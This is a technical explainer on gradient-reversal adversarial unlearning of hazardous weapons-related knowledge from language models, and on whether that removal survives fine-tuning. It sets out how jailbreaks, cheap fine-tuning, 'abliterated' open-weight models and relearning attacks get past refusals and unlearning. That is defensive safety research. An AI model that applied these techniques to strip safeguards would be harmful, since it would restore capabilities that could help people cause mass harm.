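# Gradient-reversal adversarial removal of hazardous capabilities from language models, and whether it survives fine-tuning

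## Hazardous capabilities, unlearning and the problem of fine-tuning

Gradient reversal trains a neural network so that its internal representation of an input stops carrying some chosen piece of information. Researchers devised it to help classifiers handle data from a new source. In principle it could also be used for machine unlearning, which means changing a trained language model so that it loses one capability and keeps the others. A known weakness of unlearning is that further training may restore the lost capability, sometimes quickly. Nobody appears to have published a test of gradient reversal on weapons-related knowledge, so any judgement about how well it would withstand further training has to rely mostly on theory, experiments with small classifiers and results from other unlearning methods.

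A hazardous capability is knowledge or skill in a model that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Biological, chemical and cyber weapons are the usual examples. A language model picks up such knowledge during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. For example, facts about viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) are useful in gene therapy but could also help a weapons programme.

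### Why developers want more than refusals

The standard safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests. The model still has the hazardous knowledge, and attackers keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed unlearning partly because a jailbroken model can't provide knowledge it lacks. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and they class refusal training as suppression. Unlearning is meant to remove the capability, but they note recent evidence that it too can leave traces.

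The difference matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A company that keeps its weights private can filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that these safeguards don't carry over to open-weight models, because users can switch the filters off and nobody can monitor them or recall the copies they have downloaded. Users can also remove a model's refusals. CTC Sentinel (2026) describes an almost complete absence of guardrails in open-weight models modified in this way, known as "abliterated" models. The risk grows as models become more capable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months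 behind the leading private ones.

Keeping weights private does not fully solve the problem either, because many companies sell fine-tuning (further training) of their models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on ten adversarial examples through OpenAI's service compromised its safety training for under $0.20.

A developer can also keep hazardous text out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. But filtering has to come before the expensive part of training, and a developer who later finds a gap in the filter may have to start again. Unlearning is appealing mainly because it works on the finished model.

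### Features, gradients, and the forget and retain sets

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers, the features, and passes them to the next, and the last layer turns them into a prediction of the next word. During training a loss function scores how wrong the predictions are. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

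θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure after pretraining, on a smaller and more specific dataset. Developers fine-tune to teach refusals. Many unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss, and attackers fine-tune to undo both the refusals and the unlearning.

Unlearning methods usually use a forget set of text representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep. The loss combines them as L = L_forget + α L_retain, where α sets the weight given to retention. In Li and colleagues' RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the forget term pushes the model's features on hazardous text towards a random vector, while the retain term keeps its features on harmless text near their original values. Gradient reversal would use a different forget term, which falls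 as a small classifier gets worse at detecting the unwanted signal in the features.

The choice of text for unlearning affects what else the model loses. Li and colleagues took their biology forget set from the PubMed papers on which their test questions were based, and their cybersecurity forget set from GitHub. They also prepared retain sets of harmless text on the same two subjects, but the method worked better with general encyclopedia text, because closely related material risked teaching the model what it was supposed to lose. Removal was less precise as a result, and the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology while keeping its knowledge of college biology.

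### What WMDP measures

The same paper introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a widely used test for this kind of unlearning. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity.

WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. A public list of questions about building weapons would itself be dangerous, so the specialists who wrote WMDP asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. To check that the proxy is accurate, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the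 knowledge an attacker would need. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help an attacker, since it may have all the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. Recent open-weight models do score high on the biology questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

Some of the questions can also be answered without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side. These precautions matter especially in fine-tuning tests, because an attack that only teaches a model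 to exploit the multiple-choice format would otherwise look as if it had recovered biology knowledge.

### Three outcomes of unlearning

When researchers report that a capability is gone, they may mean any of three things:

1. The model no longer shows the capability. On direct questions it refuses, errs or scores near chance.
2. Its features no longer reveal the capability. A new classifier cannot read the right answers from them.
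3. Its weights no longer make the capability cheap to regain. Anyone who wants it back has to teach it much as they would teach a model that never had it.

Researchers cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether it has lost information or only stopped outputting it, so they also use a fresh probe. They freeze the unlearned model, record its features on a set of questions and train a small classifier to pick the right option from those features. Li and colleagues trained such probes at every layer on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the team concluded that its method did more than mask the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, find such results less convincing. They point out that probes fail on RMU models but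 jailbreaks can still extract the answers, so the information must remain somewhere in the weights.

RMU's design makes this plausible. The method updates only three neighbouring layers, so every later layer keeps its original weights and any knowledge stored in them. RMU stops the later layers from using that knowledge by scrambling the features they receive, and an attacker may only need to repair the scrambling.

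Deeb and Roger give complete removal from the weights an exact form. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Had the true year been 1949, in other words, the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from the random variation between training runs. In practice researchers estimate this by attacking the model and seeing what comes back.

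Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require that much. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so their practical standard for a defence is how difficult and expensive it makes that work. They doubt that present defences meet even this standard, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The difficulty for gradient reversal is that it works on the features, while an attacker with the weights can change how the model computes them.

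### Relearning attacks and their data

A relearning attack is fine-tuning that aims to restore what unlearning removed. It can require little data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that fewer than 100 examples are enough to reverse some protections of open-weight models. The conclusions we can draw from a successful attack depend on the text the attacker used.

The most direct choice of fine-tuning data is the forget set itself. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models for up to 10,000 steps on the WMDP biology forget set, about 305 million tokens (word fragments). This kind of attack helps a developer estimate what a well-supplied adversary could do. But it is ambiguous evidence about what unlearning left behind, because the text may contain the answers, and a model that never had this knowledge could acquire some of it during the attack.

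Fine-tuning on unrelated text helps distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. General encyclopedia articles should teach very little dual-use virology, so if a model's virology scores rise after training on them, the knowledge was almost certainly already there. Unchanged scores are weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, since the training may not have affected whatever suppresses it. Reports differ on how often unrelated text is enough to restore the knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites leading unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of samples from the forget set or close to it restored the lost answers, but unrelated samples did not.

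Fine-tuning on related data, which covers the same subject but omits the tested facts, is the most informative case, and Deeb and Roger built their test around it. They collected facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of separate historical events, and divided them into five parts of 157. After unlearning all five, they fine-tuned the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. If the model now answers the held-out questions, the fine-tuning cannot have supplied the answers, so it must have undone whatever kept the model from giving them. The test has a good chance of detecting hidden knowledge because unlearning acted on all five parts together, so weakening its effect on four is likely to weaken it on the fifth.

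The inference depends on the facts being independent of one another. Some questions in the published version of WMDP rely on the same information, so Deeb and Roger had to filter them out. They also see no easy way to apply the test to a skill such as programming, which does not divide into independent facts. A failed attack also does not prove that the facts were removed, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass the test.

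In practice, relearning data can be more or less related to the forgotten subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, includes relearning texts at several levels of relevance. In one case, the most relevant text was film and celebrity material loosely related to the forgotten subject, followed by text about car brands and then Latin filler. Models recovered more of what they had unlearned when the relearning data overlapped more with the data used for unlearning.

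### Recovered share and the never-trained control

Test scores before and after an attack need a common scale. The recovered share is the part of the removed performance that returns:

recovered share = (after attack − before attack) / (original − before attack)

Suppose a model scores 65% on a test, 30% after unlearning and 58% after a relearning attack. Unlearning removed 35 points and the attack restored 28, so the recovered share is 28/35, or 80%. A gentler method might lower the score only to 50%, with the attack raising it to 62%. The attack then restores only 12 points, but that is still 80% of what the method removed. Comparing raw gains would make the second method look much more robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) raises the same problem with comparing gains from different starting scores, and addresses it by comparing versions of the models whose scores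 match before the attack.

Deeb and Roger instead report the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the original model in the example above reached 66%, the recovery rate would be 58/66, or 88%. This measure is not interchangeable with the recovered share, because if the attack had achieved nothing and left the score at 30%, the recovered share would be zero but the recovery rate would still be 45%.

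A high recovered share can also mislead when unlearning has badly damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports an example using gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the forget set. After a fine-tuning attack, one model regained 16.5 points on the forgotten material, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. Fine-tuning had partly repaired a collapsed model, so evaluations should report general accuracy alongside the recovered share.

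Even a careful measurement of recovery doesn't show how much of it the model newly learned during the attack. Deeb and Roger criticize earlier work for counting the steps or examples needed for relearning without a baseline, which makes it impossible to tell whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. A never-trained control provides that baseline. It is a comparable model that never saw the forget data and undergoes the same attack. Suppose that in the first example the control also starts at 30%. If it climbs to 55%, new learning could account for 25 of the 28 recovered points. If it stops at 32%, new learning accounts for about two, and the rest was probably already in the weights. Deeb and Roger ran a similar check with randomly invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them was trained on some and reached at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing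 among four options.

Such controls are scarce. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a model retrained without the forget data as the traditional ideal for unlearning, but one that is generally infeasible for large language models because retraining is expensive and the training data is secret. O'Brien and colleagues did pretrain several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, despite the cost. It is cheaper to fine-tune a model on invented facts, unlearn them, and compare the result with a copy that was never trained on them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a retrained model in this way, and other methods fall short of it in relearning tests on fictitious facts. But tests on invented facts may make a method look more robust than it is. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, two of three unlearning methods resisted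 attack far better on birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining, which is where hazardous knowledge mostly comes from.

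## How gradient reversal works and how it becomes an unlearning method

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal for domain adaptation, which means training a network on labelled data from one setting (the source domain) so that it also works on unlabelled data from another (the target domain). This is useful because labelled data is often scarce in the setting that matters. For example, a developer who wants software to read house numbers in street photographs can generate hundreds of thousands of labelled digits from computer fonts, but a classifier trained on these makes more mistakes on real photographs. Gradient reversal trains the network to rely on features that look alike in both domains.

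### The domain-adversarial network

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, set out the design in full. It has three parts:

- The encoder, with weights θ_f, turns an input into features.
- The label predictor, with weights θ_y, turns the features into the answer the developer wants, such as which digit an image shows.
- The domain classifier, with weights θ_d, reads the same features and predicts which domain the input came from. It is the adversary.

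The label predictor's loss, L_y, uses only source images, because only those have labels. The domain classifier's loss, L_d, uses images from both domains. In the image experiments, each batch was half source and half target images.

The domain classifier serves as a measuring instrument. There are many features and their distribution keeps shifting during training, so it is hard to calculate directly how much two sets of them differ. But if a well-trained classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, they are probably similar. The encoder therefore learns to raise L_d while the domain classifier learns to lower it. Both goals fit into one expression:

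E = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

The encoder and the label predictor minimise E, and the domain classifier maximises it. The number λ sets how much the encoder gives up on the main task in order to hide the domain. Training looks for a saddle point, a setting of the weights at which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In practice this means repeating three updates, with step size η:

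θ_f ← θ_f − η (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

θ_y ← θ_y − η ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − η ∂L_d/∂θ_d

These updates are ordinary gradient descent except for the minus sign in front of λ. With a plus sign, the encoder would help the domain classifier by making the two domains' features more different.

The gradient reversal layer (GRL) lets standard software produce that minus sign. It sits between the encoder and the domain classifier and has no weights of its own. On the forward pass, it passes the features through unchanged. On the backward pass, which computes gradients from the last layer to the first, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The backward pass reaches the domain classifier before the GRL, so the classifier gets the normal gradient and only the encoder gets the reversed one. A developer can then train as usual on the sum of the two losses.

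Ganin and colleagues did not apply the reversal at full strength from the start. An untrained domain classifier gives nearly random gradients, so they raised λ from 0 to 1 over the run:

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. λ rises steeply at first, reaching 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applied only to the encoder. The domain classifier trained at full strength throughout, so that it would learn as fast as the label predictor.

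On the house-number problem, Ganin and colleagues generated about 500,000 digit images from fonts and used unlabelled street photographs as the target. The method closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between a network trained only on the synthetic digits and one trained on labelled photographs.

### One update by hand

A network with a single weight can show what the reversal does. Its encoder turns an input s into the feature h = w·s, and with w = s = 1, h = 1. The adversary estimates the probability that the label is 1 with the logistic function, σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which gives 0.731. If the true label is 1, the adversary's loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313.

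The gradient of this loss with respect to h is σ(h) − 1 = −0.269. To get the gradient on w we multiply by s, which leaves it at −0.269. The negative sign means that a larger w would lower the adversary's loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 1, the two possible updates are:

- Ordinary descent: w ← 1 − 0.1 × (−0.269) = 1.027
- Gradient reversal: w ← 1 − 0.1 × (+0.269) = 0.973

The adversary gives the correct label a probability of 0.736 after the ordinary update and 0.726 after the reversed update, so the encoder has made the signal slightly weaker.

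But the adversary also learns. Suppose it multiplies h by its own weight v, which also starts at 1. The gradient on v is also −0.269, but it is not reversed, so v rises to 1.027. The adversary's new score is 1.027 × 0.973 = 0.999, almost the same as before, because the increase in v offsets the shrinking of the signal. The encoder makes lasting progress only by removing the signal in a way that no change to v can undo. In this example that means w = 0, which makes the feature the same for every input.

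### SURE: gradient reversal for unlearning

To turn this design into an unlearning method, a developer has to choose two new sets of data for the adversary to tell apart. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the first paper to do so. Its method, SURE, is meant to protect privacy in image classifiers. For example, if someone asks a company to delete their photographs, the company can use SURE to try to make its trained classifier behave as though it had never been trained on them.

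SURE trains an adversary to distinguish the forget set from a validation set of similar images that the network never trained on. If the adversary fails, the network produces similar features for both sets, as it should if it had never trained on the forget set. The retain set would be the wrong comparison because the network trained on those images too.

The loss has two terms. One is the ordinary classification loss on the retain set, which keeps the network accurate. The other is the adversary's loss on the forget and validation images, and its gradient reaches the encoder through a GRL. The encoder and classifier start from their trained weights, and the adversary, a small two-layer network, starts from random weights.

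Most of the experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Sepahvand and colleagues retrained a network from scratch without the forget set and measured the gap between each unlearning method's accuracy and that network's. The table gives these gaps in percentage points for unlearning images from one class, averaged over five forget sets. A perfect method would score zero in every column.

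| Method | Retained images | Forgotten images | Test images | Test images of the affected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.46 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| L1-sparse (fine-tunes on retained images while pushing weights towards zero) | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.62 | 2.04 |
| SCRUB (trains the network to disagree with its original version on forgotten images) | 1.50 | 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| Random labels (trains on forgotten images with random labels) | 7.82 | 4.2 | 0.40 | 2.34 |

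SURE comes closest in three of the four columns, though some of the differences are within the variation between runs. For instance, SCRUB's gap on forgotten images has a spread of 2.5 points. The figures also come from the best epoch (pass through the data) of each run. When the team averaged the five best epochs instead, SURE's gap on forgotten images grew from 1.0 to 2.5 points, but it was still the smallest of the four.

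The team also trained a simple classifier on the network's features to tell forgotten images from test images. SURE's result was again the closest to the retrained network's. But SURE needs more updates than its rivals, and its extra adversary makes it slower than L1-sparse. On a larger type of network, a small vision transformer, SURE beat L1-sparse on four of seven measures for class unlearning and lost on three.

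These are good results for a privacy method, but removing a hazardous capability is a different problem. A classifier that forgets 100 pictures from one class should still recognise that class, and SURE's success depends on this. A developer removing weapons knowledge wants the model to fail on new questions about the subject as well as on the texts in the forget set. The team also did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the forgotten information back.

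### Building a version for language models

A language model has no separate encoder and label predictor, but a developer can divide it at any layer. The layers up to that point act as the encoder, and the layers after it turn the features into predictions of the next word. The adversary attaches at the dividing line. One round of training would then go as follows:

1. Run a batch of forget text and a batch of benign text through the model.
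2. Record the features at the chosen layer and let the adversary make its predictions from them.
3. Update the adversary to lower its loss, and use the reversed gradient to update the layers below it.
4. Update the model on retain text so that its normal predictions stay the same.

If L_adv is the adversary's loss, the forget term in the overall loss is L_forget = −λ L_adv.

Without the fourth step, the model could satisfy the objective by giving every text identical features. An adversary could learn nothing from them, but the rest of the model could no longer use them to produce sensible text. The retain loss penalizes this collapse. A common choice of retain loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the edited model's probabilities for the next word depart from the original model's. It is zero when the two agree.

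The layer where the adversary is attached strongly affects whether the removal survives later fine-tuning, because the reversed gradient reaches only the weights below the adversary. If the adversary sits in the middle of the model, the upper layers change only through the retain loss, which is designed to keep them as they were, so any hazardous facts stored there may survive. If the adversary sits near the top, its gradient reaches almost every weight, but training can meet the objective by scrambling the features just before the adversary reads them, without erasing the facts everywhere they are stored.

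The developer also has to decide which features the adversary reads. A language model produces a separate list of features for every token. The adversary might read each list separately, the average over a passage, or only the lists for the user's question. Averaging can weaken a signal that is strong at only a few tokens. If the adversary reads only questions, training doesn't push the model to change the features of its answers.

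Two papers apply methods along these lines to language models. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove toxic language with a GRL and an adversary that reads every token at the model's last block. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) comes closest to testing gradient reversal on hazardous knowledge. It trains an adversary to tell hazardous cybersecurity questions from ordinary ones, but its main version has no GRL.

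Easley and Farquhar first train the adversary until it is reliable, using the question's features two-thirds of the way up the model. Then they freeze the adversary and update the model so that hazardous questions get a lower hazard score, with a Kullback–Leibler retain loss on benign text. After that, they retrain the adversary and repeat the process. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, this cut accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58% to 37%. They judged 20 of a sample of 128 of these questions harmless, so they put the ideal score at 30% or somewhat higher, above the 25% expected from guessing. Performance on harmless computing questions barely changed.

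On the same model, RMU, the random-vector method, lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 24 points, compared with 21 for the new method, but after RMU the model's answers were often nonsense. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU lowered accuracy by 19 points and the new method by 22.

Easley and Farquhar also tried a GRL in place of the alternating phases and found it worked less well. They give no figures for this and don't name the task. They warn that their method does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, since the model may still hold the knowledge in a form it no longer expresses.

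Gradient reversal has also been used on CLIP, a model that connects images and text. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the adversary learns to tell random noise from the images in DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, paintings and sketches. The method also uses a retention loss on captioned images and the λ schedule described above.

### What the adversary should predict

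All the constructions so far use a domain-label adversary, which predicts which set an input came from. A developer could instead use a task-label adversary, which performs the unwanted task. Given the model's features for a multiple-choice question about making a virus more transmissible, a domain-label adversary would predict "hazardous" or "benign", while a task-label adversary would predict the correct option.

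When a domain-label adversary can't tell hazardous questions from benign ones at all, the two sets produce similar features, but the right answers to the hazardous questions may still be readable from those features. When a model can answer a benign question, its features may well encode the answer, so features that encode the answer to a hazardous question need not look unusual. Defeating the adversary might lead the later layers to treat a question about a dangerous virus as a routine one and give a vague or wrong answer, but it doesn't guarantee this.

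Erasing the difference between hazardous and benign text could also weaken refusals, because a model has to recognise a hazardous request to refuse it.

Which features the model loses depends largely on the benign set. If the set consists of general encyclopedia articles, the adversary can probably separate it from the hazardous text most easily by subject, and the model will lose features that mark a text as biology. If it consists of harmless virology, the remaining difference is closer to the hazard itself but subtler and harder to learn. Easley and Farquhar expect a domain-label adversary to do best when some general property separates the two sets. They regard TOFU, a benchmark on which a model must forget an arbitrary selection of invented authors, as a possible worst case, because the adversary can only memorise which authors are on the list.

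A task-label adversary targets the capability more directly. In the domain-adversarial network, it would correspond to a second label predictor placed behind a GRL. If the adversary cannot predict the answers, the features at that layer do not reveal them, at least to a classifier of that size. Later layers may still produce the answers, since the model only needs to recognise the question and have the fact stored in those layers.

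The target accuracy for a task-label adversary is chance. A score of 0% would be a bad sign, because an adversary that always picks a wrong option is still getting information about the right one. The developer also needs many hazardous questions with correct answers, because the adversary can memorise a small set. It would then answer correctly whenever it recognised a question, even if the model had never known the answer, and the reversed gradient would push the model to hide which question it had received.

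Researchers have used task-label adversaries on smaller networks, a technique called adversarial censoring. They have not yet used a task-label adversary with a GRL to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model, or fully tested a domain-label adversary with a GRL on WMDP's biology questions.

### The difference from gradient ascent

Gradient ascent also flips a sign, and it is easy to confuse with gradient reversal. It takes the model's usual loss on the forget set and moves all the weights to increase it:

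θ ← θ + η ∇L_forget(θ)

Here L_forget is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word that comes next. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out, this quantity has no upper limit. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.001, for example, raises the loss from 2.3 to 6.9. Training can therefore keep raising the loss long after the model has stopped giving useful answers, and do increasing damage to the model's other abilities.

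Gradient reversal trains the encoder to raise the loss of a separate classifier, the adversary, but the encoder can raise it only so far because the adversary is also learning. An adversary separating two sets of equal size can always output a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. A well-trained adversary never does worse than that on its training data, so the encoder can't raise the loss further once the features carry no usable signal. This limit disappears if the adversary stops learning, because the encoder can then make the adversary's wrong predictions more and more confident, which increases the loss without bound.

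Gradient ascent also acts on the model's outputs, whereas gradient reversal targets its internal representations. Gradient ascent can make a word less likely without changing the features the model would have used to predict it. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, it increases the loss on the forget set without necessarily removing the underlying representations.

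Gradient reversal gives the lower layers the same gradient as gradient ascent when the task-label adversary predicts the next word of hazardous text and is a frozen copy of the model's own upper layers. If the copy is unfrozen, it learns to recover whatever the features still contain, and the lower layers have to respond. The model is then in effect training against an attacker who retrains only the upper layers, but a real attacker with the weights can retrain the lower layers as well.

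### Instability and its remedies

Training two networks against each other is harder than training one. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tried adversarial training early in *BLIND*, their study of racial and gender bias in text classifiers, but gave it up as "highly unstable and impractical". They used BERT and a related model, both far smaller than today's leading language models.

The one-weight example shows how this can happen. Let inputs with s = 1 have label 1 and inputs with s = −1 have label 0, in equal numbers. The saddle point is v = w = 0, where the feature carries no signal and the adversary gives it no weight. Simultaneous updates never reach this point. The encoder pushes w through zero, which reverses the meaning of the feature. The adversary then changes the sign of v, and the encoder pushes w back the other way. Because v² + w² grows slightly at every step, the two weights circle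 the saddle point and drift away from it. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it.

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, treat the problem as a flaw in the optimiser. They show that gradient descent can lose its convergence guarantee in this kind of game. They replace it with Runge–Kutta methods, which take several gradient measurements per step and so follow a curved path more accurately. In domain adaptation, this improved results by up to 3.5% in less than half the usual number of training iterations.

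Outliers can also disrupt the encoder, because the adversary can send back a very large gradient when it is badly wrong about a single unusual example. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (Jung and Kim, 2020) used a GRL to remove traces of the speaker's identity from a speech synthesiser's text features. Following earlier work, it clipped the gradients, limiting their size to 0.1.

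Easley and Farquhar point to the opposite case, in which the gradient is too small. In the worked example, the adversary's score was 1 and the gradient was −0.269. At a score of 5, the adversary is more than 99% sure of the correct label, and the gradient is only −0.007, about forty times smaller. The encoder therefore gets almost no gradient from the examples whose labels are easiest to predict, although these are the examples whose representations it most needs to change. Easley and Farquhar suggest this as a reason why the GRL did worse than their alternating phases. Ganin and colleagues had noticed a related difficulty early in training, when the two domains are still very different, and pointed out that the encoder could use a modified loss with a stronger gradient.

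Increasing λ gradually helps early in training, and it seems even more useful for unlearning than for domain adaptation. A new adversary attached to a trained language model starts with random weights, and at full strength its first gradients would damage useful features for no benefit. Training the adversary for a while before any reversal has a similar effect. Keeping it well trained afterwards takes more computation, but if it doesn't keep up with changes in the model, its loss rises and the developer may wrongly conclude that the signal is gone.

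Training can be stable. When Sepahvand and colleagues varied SURE's learning rate and the weight on its retain loss by up to 20% in either direction, its results changed little. They also tuned the method for a forget set of 500 images and used the same settings for sets of 100 and 10, where its advantage over the other methods grew. Those tests used a small image network, so they are weak evidence of how much tuning a language model with billions of weights would need.

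## Theory: what a defeated adversary does and does not guarantee

If the encoder defeats an optimal adversary, hazardous and benign texts produce identical distributions of features. This is a weaker guarantee about the capability, because features with matching distributions can still contain the answers to hazardous questions, and an attacker with the weights can retrain the layers that produce the features.

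### The ideal optimum

Take a domain-label adversary that sees hazardous and benign texts equally often. Let p(z) be the probability that a hazardous text produces the features z, and q(z) the same probability for a benign text. The adversary outputs a(z), its estimate of the probability that the text is hazardous. Its average loss is

L = −½ Σ p(z) ln a(z) − ½ Σ q(z) ln(1 − a(z))

where the sums run over all possible features. An ideal adversary can choose a(z) separately for each z, so it only has to minimise −p ln a − q ln(1 − a) at one point at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives p/a = q/(1 − a), and therefore

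a*(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

For example, if hazardous texts produce certain features three times as often as benign texts do, the best estimate for those features is 0.75.

To find the lowest possible loss, let m = (p + q)/2 be the average of the two distributions. Then a* = p/(2m), and each logarithm splits into two parts, such as ln(p/m) − ln 2. The loss becomes

L* = ln 2 − [½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)] = ln 2 − JS(p, q)

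The expression in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from m. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2 when they do not overlap. The encoder therefore reaches the limit of ln 2 against an ideal adversary only when p = q.

Goodfellow and colleagues published this argument in 2014 about generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic synthetic data. Farashah, Shi and colleagues adapt it in *TEA* (2026) to removing concepts from text-to-image models. They assume that the adversary can be any function, and that some encoder can equalise the two distributions without changing the features of harmless prompts too much. Under these assumptions, they prove that matched features are an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can improve by changing alone. They don't prove that training will reach this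 equilibrium.

*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) states a theorem that gradient descent drives the information about the concept to zero during training. But the theorem assumes that the adversary reaches its optimum at every step, and its short proof relies on standard convergence results for generative adversarial networks. In practice, the adversary usually gets only a few updates before the encoder changes again. The one-weight example in the previous section circled its saddle point without reaching it.

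### What a real adversary's loss shows

When the two sets are the same size, the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information I between the features and the domain label. The remaining information is therefore ln 2 − L*. A real adversary's loss L can't be lower than the ideal loss L*, so

I ≥ ln 2 − L

Suppose the encoder outputs a single feature, which is 1 for 80% of hazardous texts and 20% of benign ones, and 0 otherwise. The ideal adversary outputs 0.8 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0. Its loss is 0.500, so 0.193 nats of information remain. A half-trained adversary that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.592, which shows only that at least 0.101 nats remain. If the adversary always outputs 0.5, its loss is ln 2, or 0.693, and the bound falls to zero even though the feature hasn't changed.

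A low loss therefore proves that the signal is still there, but a loss of ln 2 or more doesn't prove that it has gone, because the adversary may be too small or badly trained. *Deep Concept Removal* (2023) describes the adversary's negative loss as a proxy for mutual information, but the inequality shows that this proxy is informative only when the loss is low. Even then, the loss has to be measured on new texts, because an adversary that has memorised its training examples can have a low loss on them even if the signal has gone.

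In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) replace the adversary with a single information-theoretic objective that they can optimise directly. They report that this matches or beats leading adversarial methods at learning fair representations.

Even a perfect match applies only to the kinds of text that the adversary was trained on. If all the hazardous examples were exam questions in English, the same questions in another language might still produce distinctive features.

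### Matched features that contain every answer

A domain-label adversary can fail to remove a capability even at the ideal optimum. For example, suppose a model receives yes-or-no questions, half of them hazardous and half benign, and "yes" is the right answer to half the questions in each group. The encoder stores the answer as one feature, h = +1 for yes and h = −1 for no.

Half of the questions with h = +1 are hazardous, and so are half of those with h = −1. The feature therefore contains no information about the domain, and the adversary's best option is to output 0.5 every time, which gives a loss of ln 2 and a divergence of zero. The sign of h still gives the right answer to every hazardous question.

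A larger adversary would do no better, because the features contain no information about the domain. Further training wouldn't help either, because the ideal adversary's output doesn't depend on h, so the reversed gradient is zero and the encoder doesn't change. But an adversary trained to predict task labels could predict them from the same features immediately.

The theory of domain adaptation predicts this result. Ganin and colleagues based their method on an upper bound for a classifier's error in the target domain. Apart from terms that account for the limited number of samples, it is

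target error ≤ source error + d + β

Here d measures how well classifiers of a chosen type can tell the two domains apart by their features. It is twice the largest difference between the share of one domain that such a classifier flags and the share of the other that it flags. The last term, β, reflects the lowest combined error that a single classifier of that type can achieve on the two domains.

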